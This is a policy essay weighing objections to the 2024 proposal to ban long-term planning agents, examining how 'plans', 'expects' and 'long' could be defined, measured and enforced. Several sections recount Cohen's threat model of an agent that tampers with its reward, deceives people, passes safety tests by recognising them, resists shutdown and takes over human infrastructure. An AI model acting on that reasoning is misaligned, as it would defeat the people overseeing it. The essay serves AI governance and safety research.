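# Objections to banning long-term planning agents: definition, verification and enforcement

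## What the 2024 proposal would forbid, and who has objected

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability. They fear that an agent that plans far better than people do would act to stop people from switching it off or withholding what it pursues. The European Union's AI Act lets companies build the largest general-purpose models if they meet duties such as technical documentation. The 2024 proposal is stricter because, they argue, nobody can safely test the systems it would ban.

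### Agents, planning and the ways to train them

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) uses the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This includes both a thermostat and a program that reads email and books flights. Planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences, as a chess program does when it works through possible replies before it moves. The horizon is how far into the future consequences count in that comparison. A chess program counts consequences only up to the end of the game, while a program that runs a shop might weigh next year's profit against this week's.

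Developers have two main ways to get such behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a system more likely to take actions that earned higher reward. The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) quotes the article's example of an agent on an online retail platform that learns to maximise profit because its reward is money. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, with no reward to maximise. For example, a driving program might learn to steer as the drivers in its recordings did.

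Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mix the two. They first learn to predict the next piece of human-written text, which is imitation. Developers then usually apply RL, with people's ratings of the answers as the reward. Cohen called the result an "unholy hybrid" in an interview recorded in September 2024 for the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. Reasoning models are language models that rely more on RL, which is largely how they learn to write out long working before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples.

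A language model becomes an agent when software gives it tools and repeated turns. A common method is to prompt the model to plan before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) found that this wastes computation and worsens performance on long tasks, but that never planning also limits performance. The paper's remedy is to train the model to decide when planning is worthwhile. How much such an agent plans therefore depends partly on tuning, and it can change from one step to the next.

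### The argument for a ban

The 2024 proposal argues that a capable agent that maximises reward gains by securing its reward against human interference. It also argues that a safety test either gives the agent a real chance to escape or is a sham that a capable agent can recognise and pass by behaving well. It concludes that developers should not build such agents until someone can show that they are safe.

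If the retail agent could write any figure into the ledger that records its profit, and nobody could correct the ledger afterwards, it would score higher by doing that than by selling shoes. More generally, Cohen and colleagues say that a system whose objective is reward, and from which people at some point withhold it, has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. They say that the incentive to deceive people and thwart human control extends from RL agents to long-term planners in general.

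Cohen developed a more careful version of the argument with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne in a paper for *AI Magazine*, and he explained its assumptions in the Center for AI Policy interview. The first is that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person can. The second is that it acts rationally under uncertainty, which includes gathering information whenever the benefit outweighs the downsides. The agent is also assumed not to rule out in advance that tampering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring high reward, and experimenting with that channel is assumed not to have extreme downsides. The last assumption is that some course of action available to the agent would succeed in taking over human infrastructure. Cohen concludes that if all of these hold, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take over, set its reward to the maximum and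 keep spending energy on making an interruption less likely, since the chance of one never reaches zero. He thinks human extinction is a likely side effect.

An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the horizon matters. Suppose an agent has already set its own reward to one point per step, and people have a 1 per cent chance at each step of cutting it off permanently. If the agent counts all future steps, it can expect about 100 points, and reducing the chance of a cut-off to 0.1 per cent raises that to about 1,000. If it counts only the next ten steps, the same reduction raises its expected total from roughly 9.5 points to 9.9, so it has very little to gain by fighting anyone.

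Cohen has tried to use this in his own design. A "boxed myopic" agent works with a person in a sealed room, and its reward stops counting before the door opens, so it has no incentive to influence anything outside. He says that such an agent could be built, but that it would be awkward for business because it could not interact with the economy at high frequency. In *The loss of control of AI*, a March 2026 talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) extended this concern to three remedies: myopia, human imitation and pessimism. A pessimistic agent judges each action by the worst case among the hypotheses it finds plausible. He said that all three appear unavoidably to reduce what a system can do, and inferred that countries will have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

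The case for a ban depends as much on the claim about testing as on the claim about reward, because a regulator who could test these agents would not need to ban them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's institute at Berkeley, asks how anyone can find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. Cohen argues that a simulated opportunity would deceive only agents that fail to see through it, so a regulator could not learn from years of successful trials on those agents how more perceptive ones would behave. This argument depends on the deception failing before researchers find a better method, which Cohen offers as a prediction.

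### The parts of the proposal

In Cohen's account, legislators would define long-term planning agents in law, choose proxies for capability, and prohibit the development of agents that exceed a set threshold on those proxies. He treats reinforcement learning agents with long horizons as the central case in current research.

The article sets the threshold at systems it calls "sufficiently capable". In a passage that Osogami quotes, it proposes that regulators treat a system as dangerously capable if developers have "trained [it] with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". The test is therefore based on the resources used in training rather than on observed behaviour, which is consistent for people who distrust behavioural tests. The article gives no figure. In the interview, Cohen suggested listing the abilities that an escape would require, then estimating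 the resources and training regime that would produce them. Systems below a minimum level of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) would be exempt. He put the minimum at "10 to the 20 something" operations, then allowed that it might be "10 to the 30 something". Osogami estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model of 2024, took about 4 × 10^25, so the exponent determines whether the law would have applied to models of that size at all.

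Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, however capable they are, because a perfect imitator may need superhuman predictive ability but acts only as competently as the person it copies. He grants that someone might retrain an imitator to use that ability in pursuit of a different objective.

To enforce the ban, Cohen and colleagues want "stringent controls" on the resources needed to build the forbidden agents. They also discuss mandatory reporting and controls on production as ways to prevent unlawful development. Cohen sees two options for other countries: denying them the resources, or signing treaties under which they adopt similar rules and let others verify compliance. In the meantime, he said, export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests might help.

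The ban has no fixed end date, but it is not meant to be permanent. Cohen says governments should relax it as the science improves. He concedes that it would stop some systems that would have done no harm, and he doubts that anyone can draw the boundary tightly, but he thinks it would be riskier to wait for a tighter one.

The proposal allows that some long-term planners could be harmless. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some possible ones would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that we don't know how to make them. The proposal also doesn't depend on the AI systems of 2024 being dangerous. Cohen described that year's language models as reinforcement learners only in a technical sense, "just not very strong ones", and said their strength came from imitation. Bengio and Cohen, two of the proposal's five authors, sounded more worried within a year. *Superintelligent Agents pose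 Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) listed long-term planning among the abilities that frontier systems were rapidly developing.

### The direct responses

Few critics have responded to the article by name. The most substantial attack on its reasoning is a blog post, *Existential risks from AI?*, which appeared eleven days after the article and argues that it mischaracterises reinforcement learning. The post says that in psychology, a reward need only increase the probability of the response that led to it. The organism does not have to value rewards or seek them. Engineers could build a machine that did, but the post argues that it would perform no better at its task and might perform worse, because searching for other sources of reward would distract it. It adds that if engineers did build in self-interest, they could build in morality too.

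The post is right about the training rule. Rewarding an action makes it more likely, but doesn't guarantee a system that represents reward as a goal and pursues it. Cohen expects that as agents become more capable, those that consider different explanations of where reward comes from, and investigate them, will earn more reward in a complicated world than those that don't, so selecting for performance will favour the dangerous kind. The post assumes the opposite, and neither side offers an experiment to settle the question. Even if the post were entirely right, part of the proposal would still stand, because the ban covers agents that plan towards any long-term goal, and being switched off can still prevent an agent from achieving a goal other than reward.

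Clark (2024) objected that research would move to a freer country and that nobody can predict how a superintelligent computer will treat people. Clark made these objections in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a reader's letter to *Science*, and posted the letter to a mailing list.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet raised an indirect objection on the forum LessWrong, in an exchange that uses the term LTPA but does not discuss the *Science* article. He was replying to a forecast in *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Shortform* that governments would move quickly to bring such agents under state control. Murfet expected the difference between language models and LTPAs to become one of scale, not kind, and asked at what point a government would say "here but no further". That question applies to any law that has to define which systems it covers.

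Osogami, a researcher at IBM, finds the case against building long-term planning agents compelling. But he notes that the proposal's only specific criterion is training compute, and argues that this misses agents whose ability comes from computation at the time of use. He would limit how many steps an agent may take without human involvement.

Cohen also told the Center for AI Policy that academics are very divided. He thinks the vast majority of those who don't agree with him give one of two replies. Some say that they are not in the business of speculation. Others say that a different risk worries them more, without giving any reason why this one should not worry them. This is Cohen's own account of his critics, and he believes that his argument has gone unanswered. The account names no one, but it fits the scarcity of written replies.

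The record of objections is thin, consisting of a blog post, a letter, a forum comment about a related forecast, and a position paper by a sympathiser. Scopus, a database of academic literature, lists 32 citations of Cohen and colleagues, but these may not all be criticisms. Most of the case against the ban comes from the wider debate on AI regulation and applies to the article by extension. For example, *AI agents: why we should strategize on governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports the view that any early restriction on AI agents would stifle innovation and let rogue powers race ahead.

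The definition may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Murfet argues that there may be no gap between LTPAs and language models or reasoning systems where a regulator could draw a line. Even with a sound definition, a regulator might be unable to measure how well a system plans, particularly if the system can tell when someone is testing it. Training compute has been proposed as a substitute measure, but Osogami objects that it tracks the wrong quantity. Enforcement would require control over chips, inspections and the cooperation of other countries, and Clark expected the ban to fail at this stage. The last objection is that a successful ban would prevent people from building useful systems and require giving states the powers to stop them.

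## Testing the definition clause by clause

A ban's scope depends on how its definition is worded, and published descriptions of the definition differ. The host of the Center for AI Policy podcast read the article's version to Cohen, who did not dispute it. That version covers an algorithm "designed to produce plans" that prefers one plan to another when it "expects" the first to do more for a given goal over a long period. CHAI's summary of the article is looser, describing advanced systems "capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods". *Michael Cohen*, a profile from LawZero, the AI safety non-profit that Bengio founded, is narrower, describing algorithms that "explicitly plan over the long term using a learned model". Supply-planning software with a model written by hand, not learned, would fit the podcast wording but not LawZero's.

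A statute with the podcast wording would set four conditions: the system is designed to produce plans, it ranks them, the ranking depends on how well it expects them to serve a goal, and the goal lies over a long horizon. A regulator would have to prove all four, so a developer could avoid the ban by defeating any one of them. Most of the difficulties come from general research on agency and goals rather than from critics of the article, and they apply to the ban by extension.

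### Designed to produce plans

To establish what a system is designed to do, a regulator could look at its source code, the developer's internal documents and the training objective. This is easy for a program that contains a search routine, but much harder when planning appears in a system that nobody programmed to plan.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) documents such a case in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for looking ahead. The researchers searched its internal activity for concepts a planner would need, and found plans that predicted the long-term effects of moves. When they altered those plans, the agent's behaviour changed. The agent also benefited from extra computation before it acted, as a planner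 would. Its method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

The developer of that agent could truthfully say that it was built to solve puzzles and that the planning was a by-product. A court would have to agree if it took "designed" to refer to purpose. If it took the word to refer to effect, it would side with the regulator, but only after an investigation like the one these researchers carried out on an agent for a single puzzle game.

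Better drafting would remove much of this dispute. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "designed/trained" when describing long-term planning. If the statute included "or trained", a regulator could rely on what the training rewarded, which developers know and can record. Cohen seems to intend this reading, since he told the Center for AI Policy that long-horizon RL agents are the central case because developers optimise them for competence at long-term goals. But he also described the target as agents "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". If the statute included "explicitly", the developer of the Sokoban agent would again have a defence.

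### What it means for software to prefer and to expect

Some programs rank plans explicitly. Tree search, for example, scores branching sequences of moves, and an inspector can print the list. A learned controller may have no such list. It takes in an observation and outputs an action, so its developer could say that it never compares plans.

The developer could also dispute what counts as the algorithm. One company might sell a forecaster that only predicts outcomes, and another might sell a short program that only sorts options by a number. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary between nearly any agent and its surroundings can plausibly be drawn in several places. In one of their examples, the agent could include every layer of a neural network and the random number generator it uses, or only the last few layers. A statute could settle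 this by treating everything an operator runs together as one system, but someone would then have to prove that the separately sold parts run together.

The word "expects" causes a different problem. It could mean that the system must store a forecast of what each plan would bring about, or only that the system must act as though it had one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a regulator some support for the broader reading. It proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of goal-directed tasks must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The developer of a very general agent therefore could not escape the definition by pointing out that the agent has no forecasting module. However, the proof covers idealised, fully observed environments, and an agent with a predictive model need not use it to compare plans.

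The broad reading may also exclude almost no systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. Any competent controller would then "expect" things. The narrow reading does exclude some systems, but it encourages developers to train the forecasting into the controller, where nobody can locate it.

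The regulator also has to say what the goal is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a formal measure in which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that people can predict its decisions by assuming it optimises for that goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises this measure using variations on the example of a mouse in a maze. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese may want to eat it now, or to claim it now and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Their example would cause difficulty in a hearing about an LTPA, because the same walk is consistent with both a short-term goal and a longer one.

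Abel and colleagues add that people can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. For example, someone could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees is pursuing 20 degrees. Observation alone cannot refute such descriptions. A reward function that assigns zero to every outcome makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a system does.

These arguments are strong when a regulator can observe only a system's behaviour, but developers usually leave better evidence. They write down a reward or an objective to train or run the system, and a statute could define the "given goal" as that objective. It could fix the other contested choices in the same way. Abel and colleagues claim that any measurement of agency requires a frame of reference, and their claim allows a legislature to choose one. But such a statute would miss any goal that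 a system had acquired without anyone writing it down.

### How long is long

The discount factor used in reinforcement learning looks like a ready-made test for long-term planning. It is a number, g, between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps ahead has a weight of g^k, and the weights 1 + g + g² + … add up to 1/(1 − g). An agent that earns one point per step forever therefore values its future as much as 1/(1 − g) points received at once. Engineers treat that figure as the agent's horizon in steps, so an agent with g = 0.99 has a horizon of about 100 steps.

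The steps have no fixed length in time. At a tenth of a second per step, 100 steps take 10 seconds, and at one step a day they take 100 days. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, met this problem when they trained controllers for a simulated engine, because with g fixed, the physical horizon changed whenever they changed how often the controller acted. A law covering every system with g of 0.999 or more would catch a robot with g = 0.999 that acts ten times a second and looks 100 seconds ahead, but it would miss a supply planner with g = 0.99 and weekly steps, which looks ahead almost two years.

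Even once the step length is settled, the horizon depends on how it is measured. When g is 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps leaves out about 37 per cent of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses the point by which half of the weight has passed, which comes after about 69 steps. A developer with daily steps could choose whichever figure fell below the legal limit. The paper also describes a form of discounting that makes the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age, much as people rarely plan further ahead than the number of years they have lived. A regulator might approve such a system in its first month and find that its horizon had grown a hundredfold within a decade.

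Other systems have no discount factor to inspect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, also lists tasks that last a fixed number of steps, tasks that end when the agent reaches a final state, and tasks in which the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited run. A controller that keeps a motor turning smoothly could have this last objective, which looks like the longest horizon possible, even though the effects of each adjustment disappear within a second.

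OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, shows how much the candidate horizons can differ. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a base agent with a horizon of 180 seconds, and finds that training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes made it win more often. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, or a horizon of about 14 minutes. Games could last an hour. Each training update, however, propagated errors back through only 16 steps of about 0.133 seconds each, or 2.1 seconds of play. A developer who wanted to report a short horizon could cite the 2.1 seconds, even though OpenAI Five had learned plans that unfold over many minutes.

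An agent's behavior may not reveal its horizon either. In a small problem from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one path gives 0 points, then 50, then −50, so at the start it is worth 50g − 50g² to an agent with discount factor g. Suppose the other path gives 5 points immediately. The agent then takes the first path only if g is between about 0.11 and 0.89. An inspector who sees only that the agent refused this path can't tell whether it is very short-sighted and barely values the 50 points, or very far-sighted and also counts the loss that follows.

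"Long" has no standard technical meaning. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) counts Tic Tac Toe, which ends after at most nine moves, as an extremely simple long-horizon task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, says that researchers use the field's terms loosely. In work on memory, for example, "long-term" sometimes means beyond the current episode and sometimes beyond the current session.

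The argument for the ban is that a long horizon is dangerous because it gives an agent time to benefit from taking control. A better test than any of these could therefore define "long" as long enough for the agent to benefit from such an attempt. This threshold is in calendar time, so it doesn't depend on the size of a step. It would shrink as agents became faster, so a figure of, say, 30 days would need regular revision. The threshold also depends on where the agent acts. A week in the sealed room of Cohen's boxed agent might be safer than an hour on an open network.

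### Four systems that do not use language

The table applies the conditions to systems that have little to do with chatbots, using "designed or trained" for the first.

| System | Designed or trained to produce plans | Ranks plans | By expected service to a goal | Over a long horizon | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine with tree search | Yes, sequences of moves | Yes, with a score for each | Yes, winning the game | Many moves, but only until the game ends | Only if "long" refers to steps |
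| Power-grid or supply-chain optimiser planning years ahead | Yes, schedules for building and buying | Yes, by comparing schedules | Yes, low cost under forecast demand | Yes, years | Yes |
| Recommender trained for long-term engagement | Disputed: it puts out items to show next | Disputed: it may rank items but not sequences of them | Yes, predicted engagement | Yes, weeks or months | Depends on whether a choice of items is a plan |
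| Robot controller | Disputed if it only turns sensor readings into movements | Often impossible to see | Disputed: the goal may appear only in its training reward | Usually seconds | Usually not |

The grid optimiser is the clearest match, though few people would expect it to escape anyone's control. The recommender is more worrying and harder to classify. Chan and colleagues point out that even simple predictive algorithms, depending on their training, can follow incentives to shift users' interests instead of predicting them better. A recommender that shifted users' interests over several months would have a long-term influence, but its developer could argue that it never produced a plan.

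The capability threshold could remove most of the over-inclusion, depending on which capability legislators choose. If they follow Cohen and list the abilities that an escape would require, the ban would not cover chess engines or optimisers that model only power stations, cables and demand, because these systems have none of those abilities. But the article by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues opens by warning about RL agents that plan "far more effectively than humans". If legislators used that comparison as the threshold, the best chess engines would exceed it, and so would any optimiser that plans better than the staff who use it.

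An exemption for small training runs would also help, because engineers can write an optimiser by hand, using no training compute. The exemption would do less for a recommender that a large company had trained on billions of clicks, so the regulator would have to find out what that system can do. The regulator would also have to reassess an optimiser if its engineers extended its model to cover how suppliers negotiate or how inspectors react. Harmless matches to the definition are therefore tolerable only if someone can measure the capabilities that separate them from dangerous ones.

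### Measuring agency by degree

Chan and colleagues avoid these borderline disputes by treating agency as a matter of degree. They list four characteristics that increase it: underspecification (the extent to which a system can reach a goal without being told how), directness of impact on the world, goal-directedness and long-term planning. In their example, a system that produces a literature review from a topic alone has more agency than a search engine, whose user has to choose and read the papers. A factory robot may work for long periods without an operator but have no agency in their sense, because it affects only the product it is making.

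CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took a similar approach in a workshop report, which notes that there is no consensus definition of an agent. The report characterises agents by more complex goals, more complex environments, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires that a system generate actions, have a model of their outcomes, and adapt. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, reviews different kinds and levels of agency. The lists overlap, but using them to rank systems would produce different orders.

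Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, come closest to a measure that a regulator could use. They object that broad categories may be too strict or too permissive, and would be difficult for regulators to implement. They would instead score each system on three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without human oversight. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail. They propose to measure each dimension by applying a trained probe to the system's internal activity, and to raise or lower it with a "slider" that runs from −1 to 1. Regulators could then set different limits for different industries, with a ceiling that no developer may exceed.

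Boddy and Joseph hope that a probe would be harder to deceive than a test of outputs, because it does not depend on what the system displays. But they present the sliders as a proposal that still needs testing across fields and types of agent. They also built the method for language models, so it would not cover a grid optimiser. A more serious problem for an LTPA ban is that none of the three dimensions measures the planning horizon. A program that spends ten minutes retrying a failed train booking could score high on persistence, while a planner that looks decades ahead but gives up at the first obstacle would score low.

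A ban also needs a cut-off, so grading moves the dispute to where the cut-off should be. In an invented example, system A scores 0.9 for rigidity and 0.1 for each of the other two dimensions, and system B scores 0.4 for all three. A ceiling of 0.38 on the average forbids B and allows A, whose average is about 0.37. A ceiling of 0.5 on any single dimension forbids A and allows B. The measurements do not determine which rule is right, and each developer would have a financial reason to support the rule that allows its own product. Boddy and Joseph compare their ceiling to emission standards and nuclear material thresholds, but regulators can express those in grams. An agency score has no such unit, and they would define its scale by a particular set of calibration tests.

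Osogami would limit the number of autonomous steps, which is easier to measure. If experience showed that sequences of up to T − 1 autonomous actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow sequences of up to T, and could extend the limit as evidence accumulated. This avoids arguments about goals, but it has the same weakness as the discount factor, because a developer can choose the size of a step. Osogami's examples of an action range from uttering a word to moving a robot, and a developer could combine many small actions into one large one.

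Grading is more useful where the law imposes duties than where it forbids development. If required testing or insurance premiums rise gradually with the score, an error of 0.05 costs a developer little and is hardly worth a lawsuit, but under a ban the same error can determine whether the product is legal.

### The defence of a rough boundary

The definition covers a category of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Cohen doesn't claim that it picks out the dangerous ones. He told the Center for AI Policy that better research on which agents would take an opportunity to escape would let the ban cover fewer harmless systems. Until then, he thinks a rough boundary is less risky than waiting for a precise one.

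This means critics need to do more than point to a chess engine that meets the definition. They would have to show either that the harm from catching such systems outweighs the risk of delay, or that a better definition is close at hand. The same argument also weakens the philosophical objections. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, waiting will not produce an objective measure, and legislators will have to choose a workable convention anyway.

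The European Union's AI Act shows how a law can operate with a rough technical category. Its definition of systemic risk, as Osogami quotes it, refers to a significant impact on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Engineers couldn't test a model against those words alone, so the Act adds a presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Osogami calls such figures arbitrary, but a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data. A model below the figure can still qualify under the Act's other criteria. A provider whose model meets the definition mainly acquires duties and can go on selling it.

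California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a technical threshold with a test of consequences. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, with separate thresholds for existing models that a developer trained further. Cohen described the bill in the interview as aimed at AI that causes half a billion dollars in damage or mass casualties. Courts know how to assess damage and count deaths, but a ban on LTPAs cannot rely on a test of consequences, because it is meant to prevent an event after which no court might be able to act.

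A ban could use a presumption, as the AI Act does. The statute might presume that a system is an LTPA if its training objective counts consequences more than a stated number of days ahead. The developer, which holds the code and the training records, would then have to prove otherwise, including in any argument about "expects" and "prefers". The consequences under the AI Act are mild, but a developer who loses the argument under a ban loses the whole system. It therefore has much more reason to fight over each word, and to ask for a ruling before it spends money on training.

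Cohen's argument about the risk of waiting justifies a definition that is too wide, but not one that is too narrow. He openly accepts that a wide definition would deprive people of some useful systems. Under a narrow one, a dangerous planner falls outside the ban because its planning emerged in training or because its developer measured the horizon in a convenient unit. Legislators who accept his reasoning should therefore draft the conditions widely, with "designed or trained" and a horizon in calendar time, and rely on the capability threshold to exempt chess engines and grid optimisers.

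## Language models and reasoning systems as the hard case

Wide drafting works well for a grid optimiser, because its engineers wrote down an objective and a horizon that a regulator can read. Language models are harder to cover because they acquire the ability to plan over several rounds of training, often without anyone deciding to build a planner. This leads to the objection that the 2024 proposal treats long-horizon agents as a distinct kind of machine that a developer either builds or doesn't, when they have developed gradually from chatbots. If that is right, there is no obvious moment at which a ban would apply, and a legislature would have to choose between acting late and forbidding much of what the AI industry sells.

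Six months after the article appeared, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) noted in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* that AI agents are an old idea, and that progress in language models had prompted the new excitement about general-purpose agents. Kolt, one of the proposal's five authors, contributed to that report.

### A difference of scale

Murfet put the objection most directly, in reply to a forecast that governments would move quickly to control long-term planning agents. The forecast assumed that language models would not scale to general intelligence by themselves, and that one more innovation would produce these agents. A legislature that believed this could wait for the innovation and then ban the resulting agents.

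Murfet doubted that such a moment would come. He expected the distinction between language models and short-term planning agents to disappear within 6 to 12 months. Long-term planners would then differ from short-term ones about as much as GPT-3 differed from GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model of similar design.

Murfet's reason is that a developer can write an agent's sequence of observations, actions and rewards as tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and train the model to predict what comes next. He said that if he ran Google, he would have every work unit package such sequences for training its Gemini models, including sequences from tasks as minor as recommending apps in the Play store. If short sequences worked, the natural next step would be longer ones. He granted that algorithms made for RL arguably do this better, but thought that what a language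 model learns from the rest of its data might more than compensate on some short tasks.

This shows that one format can represent both kinds of behaviour, but not that both come with the same incentives. A model that predicts what a careful clerk would do next and a model that selects whatever brings the most reward can have the same architecture and read the same tokens, yet Cohen's argument applies only to the second.

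Laws can set limits on a continuous scale, as speed limits do, and the 2024 proposal already includes a capability threshold. But if Murfet is right, the definition would exclude few language-model agents, because most would be planners of some sort. The law would then depend almost entirely on the figure chosen for "long" and on the capability threshold.

### One model in four stages

Suppose a developer trains a language model in the usual order of stages, and another firm eventually uses it to maintain its billing software.

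The developer first trains the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of human text. The trained model can write a plausible plan for replacing a billing system because the text included similar plans. It doesn't plainly meet any of the four conditions. The developer built it to predict text. It gives higher probability to plans that people are more likely to write, whether or not those plans would work, and training scores it one token at a time.

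Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate whole answers. The model now tends to favour answers that earn good ratings, and a court could call a good rating its goal. The horizon is still a single answer. If the model recommends a cheap billing system that fails after a year, the rater scored the advice long before, so the failure never affects the training. But raters may think about next year when they score an answer, so training can indirectly favour advice that looks sensible in the long run.

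The developer then gives the model thousands of programming tasks and uses software to test the results. In this method, called RL with verifiable rewards, code earns a reward only if it passes the tests. Even if nobody tells the model to plan, it may learn to write longer reasoning in which it proposes an approach, notices a fault and tries another, because such attempts pass more often. Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, classes longer reasoning as a method that models learn, unlike methods applied from outside, such as taking the most common of many answers.

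At this point an inspector can read the model's comparison of plans. The goal is to pass the tests, and the planning horizon is the length of the task, which could be minutes or hours. People could still dispute whether the developer "designed" the model to produce plans, as they could with the Sokoban agent, whose planning emerged in training.

Finally, the billing firm puts the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, a memory file and repeated turns. The firm instructs it to keep the invoices correct until the end of the financial year. The model checks the logs each night, leaves itself notes and schedules repairs for quiet weeks. In operation, the model and scaffold together rank plans by how well they serve a goal that is months away. But nobody trained the model on consequences more than a few hours ahead, the developer did not choose the year-long goal, and the firm's programmers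 wrote only a few hundred lines of code, which contain no planning method.

A legislature could apply the ban to the reasoning stage, which would also cover a model that only solves mathematics problems, or to the scaffold, which would make the offender a firm with no laboratory and little computing power. As Bengio and colleagues summarize it, the article's core proposal concerns what developers may "build". At one point in his interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen used a broader verb, saying the law would forbid people to "run" algorithms that would produce arbitrarily competent plans, if they used enough computation that nobody could rule out an escape. That wording would also cover the firm using the scaffold.

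The long-term planning might not stay in the billing firm's software for long. Murfet thinks "scaffolding" is the wrong metaphor, because whatever passes between the model and its tools is just more tokens to learn from. The developer could train the next model on records of the agent's nightly work, so that the model itself learned the habits the firm's software had supplied. If the developer also rewarded the model for the state of the accounts at the end of the year, the result would be a long-term planner under any reading of the definition, even though it wouldn't be a new kind of machine.

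### How much is still imitation

An interviewer asked Cohen which camp the chatbots of 2024 belonged to. He first answered "We don't really know", then called them an "unholy hybrid". He credited their strength to imitation because he thought the RL algorithms were "just not that good". That assessment was reassuring on his theory, because the danger he describes comes from agents that are good at maximising reward.

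His description fits the first two stages of the billing example. Developers have since added the third on a large scale. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) describes step-by-step written reasoning as one of the main drivers of progress in language models, and reports that frontier models now routinely produce long traces of it. Imitation still supplies the language and most of the knowledge, so "hybrid" is still a fair term. But for tasks with checkable answers, it is hard to argue that the RL adds little.

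It is less clear how far the added strength extends. *A Bear Case*, a forecast written before OpenAI released GPT-5, predicts that RL on language models will not generalise meaningfully beyond areas where results are easy to verify. If so, a model might be superb at planning a proof but no better at running a business than the people whose writing it learned from. The evaluation group METR has since recorded rapid growth in the length of tasks that agents complete, but mostly on software tasks, which are easy to check.

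If *A Bear Case* is right about generalisation, language models still mostly imitate outside mathematics and programming, and Cohen's reassurance holds there. Cohen was relaxed about the chatbots of 2024 because their RL was weak, so if the paper is wrong, he has reason to worry about current products whose RL is strong. The proposal would then apply to the industry's main line of work. Critics could no longer dismiss it as a law about a hypothetical machine, but they could object that it forbids far more than its readers in 2024 would have expected.

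### Planning that nobody programmed

Networks other than the Sokoban agent also seem to plan, although nobody programmed them to. The research on such networks does not mention the ban, so it is only indirect evidence against the definition.

Some of the early evidence came from chess. Jenner and colleagues (2024), cited in Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026), found signs of learned look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. In the same year, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to reproduce a conventional chess engine's evaluations, and it played blitz chess at grandmaster strength without searching through possible moves. An inspector looking for a search routine would find none in either network.

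The best-known example of planning in a language model involves rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment in 2025, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) summarises it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that an internal feature for "rabbit" (a pattern of activity they could match to that concept) was active before the model reached the word. When they altered such features, the last word of the line changed, and so did the words leading up to it. Anthropic had not programmed a procedure for planning rhymes.

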